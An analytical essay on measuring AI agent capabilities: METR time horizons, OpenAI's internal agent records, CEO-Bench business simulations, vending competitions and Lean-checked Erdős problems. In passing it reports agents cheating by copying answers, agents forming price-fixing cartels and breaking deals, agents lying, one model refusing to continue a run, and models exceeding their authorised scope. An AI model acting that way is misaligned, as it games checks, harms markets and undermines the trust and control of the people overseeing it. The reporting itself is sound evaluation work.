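The upper limit in the middle row is more than five years of full-time work because leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks. METR does not call any of these numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models. Counting the cheating attempts as failures seems right for estimating what a user would get. But it may understate what the model could do, because an agent that copies the answer doesn't show whether it could have worked it out.

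The human times are uncertain as well. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons without treating those times as exact. METR ignores people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Including them raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, so the slope of METR's chart is much more reliable than any single point on it. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

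### The update of November 2026

METR published new results on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates publicly available models on abilities that matter for AI research and development, and concludes that these abilities are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. The new collection includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

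Longer tasks should help to measure the horizons of strong models more precisely, but they make human times expensive to collect. If three people each spend four weeks on one task at 150 dollars an hour, METR pays 72,000 dollars to measure the human time for that task. It can hardly do that for hundreds of tasks, so it has to estimate some of the times instead, and the problems ErnestScribbler found were in such estimates.

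Some abilities are still growing exponentially on verifiable tasks. The horizon on the original chart doubled about every four months. Results on the judgement tasks were different. In one of them, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful.

Designing an evaluation is a good test of judgement. The designer has to choose an ability that matters, set tasks that are neither trivial nor impossible, and foresee how a model might score well without having the ability. No program can check this, and the faults may appear only after months of use. Models are still getting better at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and other new models reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding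 that no design was useful. Perhaps the bar marks competent work, and a useful evaluation also has to give METR information it could not already get.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. METR (2026) had included a similar test, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, among the five tasks it ran over ten business days to examine Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. The test uses a set of arguments with ratings. (Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publication.) Another of the five tasks was a low-budget version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. An agent's progress in the contest can be measured by training time, but grades on the argument task depend on the raters' judgements, so a model that noticed a flaw they had missed might lose marks.

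Epoch AI had found a similar division. The three measures on which it saw progress speed up mostly covered programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It warned that progress on other kinds of work might not have sped up as much.

A change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is progress, but it is not enough to calculate a doubling time. There are few scores, each takes an expert's time, and the expert's standards may shift from one year to the next. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended tasks.

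Critics had been asking METR for messier tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin draws on the METR paper's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones: a program could score all of them, none involved other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and few punished a mistake. These differences explain why a model might do worse at a company than on the benchmark. But Witkin goes too far when he writes that we learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark, since it separates strong models from weak ones and its doubling time holds up under reanalysis. The open-ended tasks in the new collection address his complaint about automatic scoring.

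### A much shorter horizon on the screen

METR's main collection consists of software tasks, in which an agent mostly reads text and writes commands. The horizons are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent sees, and a multimodal agent that works through windows and buttons may have a much shorter horizon.

The benchmarks in the previous section allow a rough estimate of Claude Opus 4.8's time horizon on computer-use tasks. It completed 83.5% of OSWorld-Verified, where tasks typically take two minutes, and 20.6% of OSWorld 2.0, where the median is 96 minutes. A logistic curve through these two points gives a 50% horizon of about 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of less than three minutes. Opus 4.6, an older model from the same company, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, over 40 times as long.

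A curve drawn through two points from different benchmarks is weak evidence, and OSWorld 2.0 has a very strict standard for full completion. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or three in either direction, but that is not nearly enough to close the gap. Claims that agents can now do "a day's work" refer to a day of programming.

### What OpenAI's researchers get from their agents

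Records from inside AI companies provide another kind of evidence, because nobody chose the tasks for a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update to a September report, describes how the company's researchers use coding agents.

| Estimated human time for the task | Completed unaided, March 2026 (%) | Completed unaided, October 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 | 46 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 | 35 |

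OpenAI estimated how long a person would have needed for each task that researchers gave their agents, and whether the agent finished it alone. It then grouped the tasks by length and calculated the share that agents finished in each group. METR times people on the same tasks, whereas OpenAI judged the human time for work that an agent had already done or attempted. If OpenAI mistakes a one-hour job for a three-hour job, an easy success goes into the harder group. Work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

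The mix of tasks also changes. Researchers who trust their agents more may hand over harder work, which lowers the success rate, or learn which jobs suit an agent, which raises it. The records can't separate these effects from those of a better model.

Agents did best at monitoring training runs, with a 79 percent success rate, compared with 35 percent for launching runs and 25 percent for writing code for the systems that serve a model to users. In broader categories, from August to October, they succeeded at 69 percent of communication tasks, 58 percent of analysis tasks and 43 percent of research infrastructure tasks. Task length may explain part of the difference, because checking on a run is presumably quicker than writing a serving system.

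In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. In a survey, researchers typically said they would give up 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff to keep the agents for three months. So an agent that fails most four-hour tasks can still be worth a lot, at least to someone who can quickly recognise and discard a bad result.

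### Naam's case against the charts

Naam argues that such records show how far the charts overstate real ability. He calculates that agents can handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80 percent success. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for researchers setting ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

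For the other side of the comparison, Naam uses a rule of thumb that links METR's horizons to Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. Among the models METR measured, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on the index. This gives estimated horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times their real figures. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast of very rapid progress, overestimates the real figures more than a hundredfold. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. He thinks the gap is widening every month.

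The gap may well be smaller than it looks, because METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, while OpenAI's estimates presumably reflect its own staff, who know their code. Naam accepts that a specialist might need only a tenth as long. If the full factor of ten applied, the gaps would shrink from 33 and 41 to about three and four, leaving roughly two doublings.

Failures unrelated to task length also reduce the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. The agent in the worked example has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. If 15 percent of its assignments were impossible for anyone, its overall success rate would be 0.85 times the value on the curve. To reach 80 percent overall, it would need to complete 94 percent of the possible tasks, which it can do only for tasks of up to 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon would therefore fall from one hour to 15 minutes,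 while its 50% horizon would fall only from four hours to 2.8. Naam says that different allowances for such tasks barely change his conclusions, but anyone who makes the allowance has to guess how many tasks are impossible.

His claim that the gap is widening depends even more on the success rate. One can see this by taking the midpoint of each OpenAI range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing the kind of curve METR uses through the two points for each month.

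| Horizon from OpenAI's records | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

This calculation is crude, and the 80% figures lie well below the range of the data, but the one for October is close to Naam's. The records support him at an 80% success rate, where the length of real tasks that agents can complete has grown far more slowly than the chart shows. At a 50% success rate, that length has doubled every five months, nearly as fast as METR's four months. OpenAI's agents have become much better at tasks of several hours, but their reliability on short tasks has hardly changed.

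Naam is therefore right that nobody should read METR's chart as the length of assignment that an employee can delegate without checking the work. OpenAI reports, according to Newsroom America, that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. But Naam's claim that "all of those charts are wrong" is too strong, because the trend also appears in OpenAI's own records at the success rate the best-known chart uses.

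### When the agent costs more than the person

Time horizons leave out what the work costs. METR's expenditure horizon, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes, compares an agent with people by money. Let A(x) be the improvement that an agent achieves when someone spends x dollars on it, and H(x) the improvement that people achieve for the same amount. The expenditure horizon is the amount x* at which the two curves meet:

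A(x*) = H(x*)

The agent is better value than people only below x*. The costs include human labour, running the agent and computing power for experiments.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest on which the low-budget test of Opus 5.5 was based. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time of a small language model from about 45 minutes to less than two, in 82 recorded steps. METR concluded that people now need about 16 hours of work for each one-percent gain in speed, based on interviews with two of the most active contributors and a separate estimate by Claude Opus 4.6. Most of that time goes into ideas that fail, and at 150 dollars an hour, each one-percent gain costs roughly 2,500 dollars.

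Suppose an agent makes the training 0.8 percent faster for 500 dollars, but only 1.2 percent faster for 3,000. People would charge 2,000 dollars for the first gain, so the agent is cheaper. For the second, they would charge the same 3,000 dollars as the agent, so its expenditure horizon is 3,000 dollars.

Six models started from a highly optimised version of the program, and each could spend up to 10,000 dollars. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to 3,300 dollars. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 really did improve the program, by about 1 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent. People would have improved it by about 4 percent for the full 10,000 dollars. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 percent of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original.

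At 150 dollars an hour, 3,300 dollars buys 22 hours of human work. That is roughly similar to the time horizons of the strongest models in the spring, although the two methods have little in common. The agreement may be a coincidence, because METR's estimate of the human price is very uncertain and the result comes from one contest, where another improvement is hard to find after 82 earlier ones. The expenditure horizon also shows how returns diminish. An agent can make quick, cheap progress at first and then stall however much its owner spends, which a pass-or-fail test would miss.

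### Tasks of weeks and months

A constant doubling time makes extrapolation easy. The table counts a working week as 40 hours and a working month as 160.

| Starting point | Assumed doubling time | A week's task | A month's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks, 50%: 16 hours in spring 2026 | 4 months | autumn 2026 | spring 2027 |
| OpenAI's records, 50%: 2.2 hours in October 2026 | 5 months | mid-2028 | spring 2029 |
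| OpenAI's records, 80%: 16 minutes in October 2026 | 4 months | early 2029 | late 2029 |
| OpenAI's records, 80%: 16 minutes in October 2026 | 19 months | about 2038 | about 2041 |

Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index of capabilities to infer that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate, which Naam reproduces, is roughly in line with the first row.

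The forecasters who expect the fastest progress think the doubling time will shrink. Their main evidence is a METR study of Anthropic, published on 5 November. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

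The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts to earlier dates after this study. Mowshowitz collects the reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The project's forecasters all expect a "superhuman AI researcher", able to take over AI research, in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, previously had a median date of about 2030 for the superhuman researcher. Mowshowitz thinks the change is in the right direction, but he puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

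Naam expects much slower progress because he thinks we should extrapolate from records of real work. Marcus points out that a software engineer may oversee projects lasting months or years, and that completing half of the tasks that take a day or two is little evidence that an agent could handle those projects.

Both camps accept that models have improved quickly at work a program can check. They disagree about whether that progress will soon carry over to work that needs judgement. In the AI Futures forecasts, people are still needed for their "research taste", a sense of which ideas are worth trying, but models acquire enough of it within about a year. If they do, AI can speed up its own development, and the dates in the table are too late. If models' taste improves only as slowly as OpenAI's 80% horizon has, people will still have to break up a month's project, check each part and decide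 what to do next, even when an agent can write all the code.

The evaluations that METR's staff rejected are an early test of this. If a model regularly designed evaluations that the staff wanted to use, that would be strong evidence for the fast view, because choosing what to measure is a large part of a researcher's job. The Opus 5.5 generation has only just met that standard.

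## What a role demands, and the test of running a company

A task has a goal that somebody else has already chosen. A role is an ongoing responsibility, and the person who holds it also has to choose the tasks. The employee with the 48.60-euro receipt gives her agent a task, while the head of her finance department has the role of keeping the company's spending under control. He has to decide for himself which claims to examine and whether claims are even the problem.

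The expense agent gets a lot of help that the head of finance does not. Its user gives it the goal g, and most of what it needs is on the receipt or the screen. The site usually confirms or rejects the claim within seconds. No one else has to agree, and the employee is responsible for the result. For each of these kinds of help that a role lacks, the agent filling it faces another demand.

| Demand of the role | Filing one claim | Heading the finance department |
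|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals | The employee states the goal | He decides whether to cut travel, tighten the rules or leave them alone |
| Acting on hidden and noisy information | The amount is on the receipt | He has to infer from totals and rumours whether people pad their claims |
| Waiting months for feedback | The site responds at once | He learns after a year whether a stricter rule saved money |
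| Winning people's cooperation | The agent needs none | He needs managers to enforce a rule they dislike |
| Holding authority for which someone answers | The employee answers for her claim | He answers to the chief executive, the auditors and perhaps a court |

The demands also make one another harder to meet. Suppose the stricter rule saves 200,000 euros but three good salespeople leave. Whether the rule worked depends on what he was trying to achieve, and he may need months to find out why they left. It is also hard to train an agent for a role when results are this slow and open to dispute.

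### From ability to impact

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the critic of AI benchmarks who commented on METR's update, argue that an AI system, however capable it is, changes the economy only when organisations adopt it. Companies have to build useful products around the model, train their workers and reorganise, and governments have to settle the rules. The pace depends on how fast people and institutions can change, and electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread. Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is what people let it do.

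One reply is that electricity required new factories, while an agent can use a company's existing software through the same screens as its staff. A new company could also give its decisions to agents from the first day and take customers from slower rivals, without waiting for old companies to reorganise. Adoption can be quick where users can check the work themselves, as OpenAI's researchers can.

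The reply is convincing for tasks but much less so for roles. Even a new company needs a bank account, credit from suppliers and a person to sign the lease. The bank, the suppliers and the landlord all want to know who is responsible, and making the model more capable does not settle that.

### Five hundred days in charge

In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents run NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription, for 500 simulated days. The company starts with a million dollars and no customers. If its cash falls below zero, it is bankrupt and the simulation ends. Otherwise, the score is the cash left on the last day.

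The agent works by writing and running Python code. It has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding product development, adding computing capacity and negotiating with large customers. It can also query a database of 19 tables that covers subscriptions, payments, support tickets and other records. It can take any number of actions in each simulated week before moving on to the next.

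The customers fall into 26 groups, and the agent can discover some of these groups only by paying for market research. Every customer has a budget and a minimum quality for each price, and subscribes only if the product meets that minimum. The agent never sees these numbers and has to infer them from sales, cancellations, complaints and posts on a simulated social network.

The expected number of new prospects in group g on a given day is, in slightly simplified form,

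λ_g = R_g · D_g · F · (Σ_c x_c L_c + Σ_h N_h W_hg)

R_g is the company's reputation in the group, and D_g shrinks as the company runs out of people to win over. F combines the season, the economy, sudden surges in demand and reactions to the company's own posts. In the brackets, x_c is the advertising spending on channel c, and L_c is the number of prospects each dollar brings. N_h is the number of customers in group h, and W_hg measures how many people in group g they bring in by word of mouth. Because R_g multiplies everything else, a bad reputation makes every advertising dollar less effective.

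### One decision and its consequences

Suppose that on day 100 the agent doubles its advertising but buys no extra computing capacity. The mechanisms below come from the simulation, but the dates and amounts are invented.

| Day | What happens in the company | What the agent can notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | The extra advertising begins | Cash falls |
| 110 | Usage reaches 120 percent of capacity, and quality drops for every customer | More customers, so the plan seems to work |
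| 121 | Average satisfaction turns negative, and reputation starts to fall | More complaints and support tickets |
| 110 to 140 | Each customer's monthly bill comes due, and those who find the quality too low for the price cancel | Cancellations, spread over 30 days |
| 140 | Reputation is down by a fifth | The same advertising brings a fifth fewer prospects |
| Later | The bad reputation spreads to related groups | Sales weaken among customers who never had a problem |

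Satisfaction reacts slowly because customers remember recent experience. The simulation computes it as

S_t = λ_S · S_{t−1} + (1 − λ_S) · S̃_t

where S̃_t is how far today's quality exceeds or misses what the customer expects, and λ_S is the weight of the past. If λ_S is 0.9 and daily experience drops from +10 to −5, satisfaction after n days is −5 + 15 · 0.9^n, which stays positive for ten days.

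By day 140 the agent has several possible explanations for its falling sales. A competitor may have launched a better product, or the economy may have weakened. Economic figures arrive late, and if the agent blames the economy and cuts spending on support, it makes the real problem worse. More capacity in the first week of the campaign would have prevented most of the damage.

### Three models above the starting line

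Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times at its highest reasoning setting. The last column below is calculated from their results, with bankrupt runs counted as zero and every other run assumed to have gone as well as the best one.

| System | Best final cash ($ million) | Bankrupt runs out of three | Average cash at most ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 15.76 | – | – |
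| Claude Fable 5 | 12.63 | 1 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.31 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.40 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.03 | 2 | 0.01 |

Only three of the 16 models, Fable 5, Sol and Opus 4.8, finished any run with more than their starting capital of one million. Four of the other 13 went bankrupt in every run.

These figures come from the revised paper of July 2026 and differ greatly from the first ones. In June, The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported 47.15 million dollars for Fable 5, 27.8 million for Opus 4.8 and 21.3 million for GPT-5.5. All three beat the rule-based program. One Fable run had stopped because the model refused to continue, and in the other two Opus 4.8 had handled some of the requests. In the revised results no model beats the program, and GPT-5.5 has fallen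 to 33,000 dollars. Chen and colleagues don't explain the change. The program's result is the same in both versions, so whatever changed probably affected something only the agents used, such as a loophole in the simulation.

The program does not use a language model. It sells three plans at fixed prices of 12, 25 and 55 dollars and focuses on one group of customers. It spends 6,000 dollars a day improving the product for that group and 750 dollars a day advertising to it. It adjusts capacity by at most one step a week and never does market research or negotiates.

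The comparison with the program is not entirely fair to the agents. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the program and kept the best, using the same random seed (the number that fixes the simulation's chance events) as in the agents' runs. The program also looks up the best advertising channel in a table that the agents can't see. A fairer test would run the program under new seeds and make it discover the channel. Even so, its result shows that an agent could have earned more by choosing one good group and sticking to it.

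Chen and colleagues roughly estimate that a nearly perfect manager could finish with about $2.2 billion. They assume the company wins and keeps every group of customers, then cut the result by about half to allow for friction. They report no results for people, so nobody knows whether an experienced founder would do better than Fable 5.

### How the agents fail

Opus 4.7 failed because it was too cautious. After early setbacks it kept deciding to spend less, wait and protect its cash, but a company with few customers and fixed costs still loses money every day. Its best run ended with 70,620 dollars, a loss of 93 percent.

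Other models grew quickly but could not keep their gains. GPT-5.5 held $6.58 million at one point but had $33,000 at the end of its best completed run. Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in two of its three runs.

Some of the weaker models never learned how their market worked. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 put less than 20 percent of the advertising money for each group into the best channel, which is less than random choice would put there. Their early forecasts of their cash four weeks ahead were also much less accurate than those of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

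Agents also spent money on improvements that a competitor could copy. When an agent improves the product for everybody, a competitor's response can raise customers' expectations by 20 to 50 percent of the accumulated gain. Improvements for one group of customers are harder to copy. Fable 5 put 88 percent of its development money into these targeted improvements, Opus 4.8 put in 51 percent and Grok 4.20 put in 11 percent. This pattern fits the explanation, but the better models also differed from the others in many other ways. The paper also measures how often the word "if" appears in an agent's notes. This is weaker evidence of planning, because an agent can list many contingencies and act on none of them.

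The harness affected the results here too. The researchers' own harness clears the agent's history every simulated week and keeps only a memory file that the agent writes. Fable 5 in Claude Code and Sol in Codex took far fewer turns per simulated day and earned less than they did in the researchers' harness. Chen and colleagues suspect that the instructions in those products are too closely tailored to software engineering.

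In a shorter, 50-day test, no model finished above a million dollars. The researchers conclude that models are weak even at short-term goals. But Fable 5's best long run had also fallen to about 626,000 dollars by day 30, because it was investing in growth that paid off later. With only 50 days, the best plan may be to spend almost nothing. The models apparently failed to work this out, which is a failure of judgement, but the result is weak evidence of how well they can run a company.

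Newer models did much better than their predecessors. Opus 4.8's best run ended with 34 times as much cash as Opus 4.7's, and Sol's ended with 340 times as much as GPT-5.5's. The results predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the best agents available now may well beat the rule-based program.

### Shops, simulated and real

A shop is an easier business to simulate. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has them run a vending machine for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version includes adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and scores agents on their average final bank balance over five runs. Chen and colleagues report that Fable 5 turned 500 dollars into about 5,700. They consider the test easier than theirs because once an agent has found good suppliers and products, it can make steady gains by restocking.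 They also object that a language model plays the suppliers, which can reward an agent for promises no real supplier would believe.

Andon Labs has also made agents compete on the same street and let them email one another under pseudonyms. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) reported an average final balance of 11,182 dollars for Claude Opus 5, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents had coordinated their prices, but Sol soon undercut a minimum price it had proposed. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* reports that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs.

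Andon Labs' instructions have told agents to do whatever it takes to maximise their balance, so the agents may have treated the cartel as part of a game. In a real market, the cartel would be illegal in many countries, and a manager who arranged it could go to prison. An agent that arranged one would look like a better manager if it were judged only by its balance.

*RetailBench* (2026) simulates a supermarket, where the agent also has to choose what to put on the shelves and manage ageing stock. Of seven models tested over 180 days, only a few kept the shop going to the end. The best of them still finished far behind a reference policy in sales and net worth, partly because that policy has information the agents lack. But the study also finds that agents gathered too little evidence, relied on superficial signs and followed no consistent policy, which resembles the failures at NovaMind.

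Anthropic and Andon Labs have tried the same thing with a real shop in Project Vend. At first, a single agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. In a later version at a newspaper, one agent ran a large vending kiosk and a second acted as chief executive. Futurism reports that this business started with 1,000 dollars, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Adding a chief executive did not prevent this. If both agents ran on similar models, the second may have shared the first's weaknesses.

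Claude Opus 4.6 later beat its rivals from OpenAI and Google at running the simulated vending machine. That is real progress, but simulated customers only choose whether to buy a drink, while people in a real office can also persuade the agent to order a fish.

### What the simulations leave out

Chen and colleagues say they left out legal compliance, security and fundraising to keep each run affordable. NovaMind also has no staff, so no engineer can resign, hide a delay or argue that the plan is wrong. The agent spends x dollars on development and the product improves by an amount proportional to log(1 + x/χ), where χ is a constant that sets how quickly returns diminish. The competitor raises customers' expectations but never sues, breaks into the company's systems or hires away its best people.

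Even negotiation follows a formula. A large customer who rejects the agent's offers replies with a price that rises over the rounds r towards the highest price it would accept, C_max:

C_r = C_max − γ^r (C_max − f · C_max)

If C_max is 100 dollars, the first counter-offer is 60 percent of that (f = 0.6) and γ is 0.5, the customer offers 60 dollars, then 80, then 90. An agent that works out this pattern only has to wait for higher offers and accept one before the customer stops replying. A real buyer might bluff, bring in a rival supplier or sign because she trusts the seller.

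The benchmark represents the product as a single quality score because Chen and colleagues found no reliable way to judge an agent's ideas for new products. Their project page introduces the benchmark with the story of Steve Jobs in 1997, who drew a grid with four boxes and dropped every Apple product that didn't fit in one. An agent at NovaMind couldn't make that decision, but it could choose which customers to serve, and the rule-based program did well by serving only one group.

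*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) describes a different benchmark, also called CEO-Bench, that comes a little closer to testing office politics. A model has to consider advisers' views and then move resources between parts of an invented company. But the same model writes both the advisers' views and the final decision, so it never has to deal with a division head fighting for her budget. The benchmark has only 13 scenarios, and each model attempted each one once.

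### Would the winner be a chief executive?

A fixed set of rules has the highest score at NovaMind, so a high score does not show that an agent could run a company. The score measures how well an agent handles prices, advertising and capacity when information is poor and results come late. Coping with poor information and with late results are the second and third demands of a role, and an agent that did both reliably would be useful to a chief executive.

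The other demands are mostly missing from the simulation. The researchers chose the goal, cash on day 500, and the agents adapted to it. In its best run, Sol wound the company down and had no customers by day 420, and Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers even earlier. Both companies count as successes here, but shareholders in a real company like these would own some cash and a business with no revenue.

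Shareholders judge chief executives largely by money too, but they also care what the company will be worth after the measured period ends, and the law limits how the company may earn money. A chief executive has to decide how much profit to give up now for a stronger company later, and then persuade people who disagree.

A low score is better evidence than a high one, because an agent that goes bankrupt in one or two of three runs in a simplified market is not ready to run a real company alone. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since Fable 5's best run cost 265 dollars in model use for 500 days of management.

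### Titles and delegated power

Whether a company has delegated real power to an agent depends on how much money the agent can spend without approval, which contracts it can make, whether it can hire or dismiss anyone, who can overrule it and who is liable for its mistakes. An agent that drafts strategy papers for a human board has very little power, even if its title is "CEO".

Andon Labs' agents have run a shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and several radio stations, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026). Distill Intelligence reports that one agent, Mona, has closed business deals, hosted events and brought in 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales. Mona accepted a loss on one event for publicity. The sales figure comes without costs or a time period, so it doesn't show whether the business can support itself.

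These agents make decisions with real consequences, but the businesses they run are small ones that a testing company set up to see what would go wrong. Quite a lot went wrong, and ZenML lists poor long-term planning, lying, collusion and agents that people could easily manipulate. This is useful evidence about agents with limited power, but it doesn't show that an established company has put one in charge.

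The fifth demand is also a legal matter, because in most countries a company's directors must be people or other legal persons, and an agent is neither. It can't pay a fine with its own money, and losing its reputation wouldn't matter to it. A board that gave an agent full control would therefore still answer for everything the agent did, so it would have good reason to keep a person in charge of large decisions.

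### Staying within authorised scope

Delegation depends on authorised scope, the set of actions that the people in charge have permitted. The harness can enforce part of this scope, for example by blocking any payment above 5,000 dollars or withholding the password to the payroll system. Other limits exist only in words, such as "don't commit us to anything unusual", and the model has to interpret and follow them. An agent in an executive role needs many permissions to do its job, so more depends on its judgement.

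Even a small failure rate makes a failure likely if an agent stays in a role long enough. Suppose an agent takes 50 actions a working day, or 12,500 a year, and each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding its authority. The chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.9999^12,500, or 71 percent. Most breaches might be trivial, but the agent's employer would need a way to find any serious ones.

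This problem has occurred in practice with OpenAI's recent models. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that earlier models had sometimes mistaken a user's guidance for a new goal and lost track of the original request or earlier limits. It said Astra was better at keeping track of the whole task. But Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, partly because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

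GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November as a product for work such as valuing a company or writing an investment memo. IBTimes UK's account of the launch covers benchmark scores, costs and prices but includes no result on authorised scope. It reports that, on a test of questions about spreadsheets and reports, the model answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly in all five attempts, so a chief executive who relied on it for figures would still want someone to check them.

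Better scores on professional work don't show that OpenAI has solved the problem with scope. A model can write an excellent memo and then send it to someone who should not have it. A low rate of exceeding permissions in long tasks would be more convincing evidence, especially in tasks the model could finish sooner by ignoring a limit.

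## What a scientist does, and how much of it agents can do

A scientist, like a chief executive, has to choose her own goals. But she can often test a conclusion directly, whereas a chief executive can't rerun the same year with a different strategy. Suppose a biologist notices that a few bacteria survive an antibiotic. Her work then has five parts.

| Part | What she does | How she finds out whether she did it well |
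|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Decides that the survivors deserve a year of study | Other biologists take up the subject or ignore it, over several years |
| Forming a hypothesis | Supposes that the bacteria pump the drug out | The experiment supports or contradicts her |
| Designing and running the experiment | Disables the gene for the pump and counts the survivors | A failed run is usually obvious, a flawed design less so |
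| Analysing | Works out whether the difference could be chance | Anyone with the data can repeat the calculation |
| Convincing others | Writes a paper and answers objections | Reviewers accept it and other laboratories get the same result |

Agents have the best chance of doing a scientist's work in mathematics, because there a proof takes the place of the experiment and its analysis, and a computer can check a proof.

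### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A small core program called the kernel checks every step and accepts or rejects the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A mathematician still has to judge whether the result matters and confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem. For example, if a problem concerns positive whole numbers but its Lean version also allows zero, a model may disprove the Lean version using zero. The kernel would be right to accept that proof, but the original problem would remain open.

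Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a benchmark built on such checks. Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,217 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, of which 652 were unsolved in August 2026. For the benchmark, Bloom selected 68 conjectures that he considered important and difficult. Each had to be hard enough that a person's solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that earlier AI solutions to open problems did not amount to a systematic study, so they give every model the same problems and the same budget.

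In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can use mathematical software and 476,000 papers from before 2023. It must write a complete Lean proof or disproof of the conjecture. A separate program then checks that the proof is valid and that it proves exactly the given statement.

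GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It disproved problem 74 with a counterexample after 15 hours, for $218, and proved problem 126 after 16 hours, for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, usually with larger budgets, and it solved three more.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution ($) |
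|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | 405 and 1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | 47 to 271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | 154 to 249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | 363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | 617 |

All the attempts together cost over 220,000 dollars, or more than 44,000 for each problem solved, although the individual solutions look cheap. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems produced nothing. As with computer tasks, the agent can solve some problems every time and others not at all.

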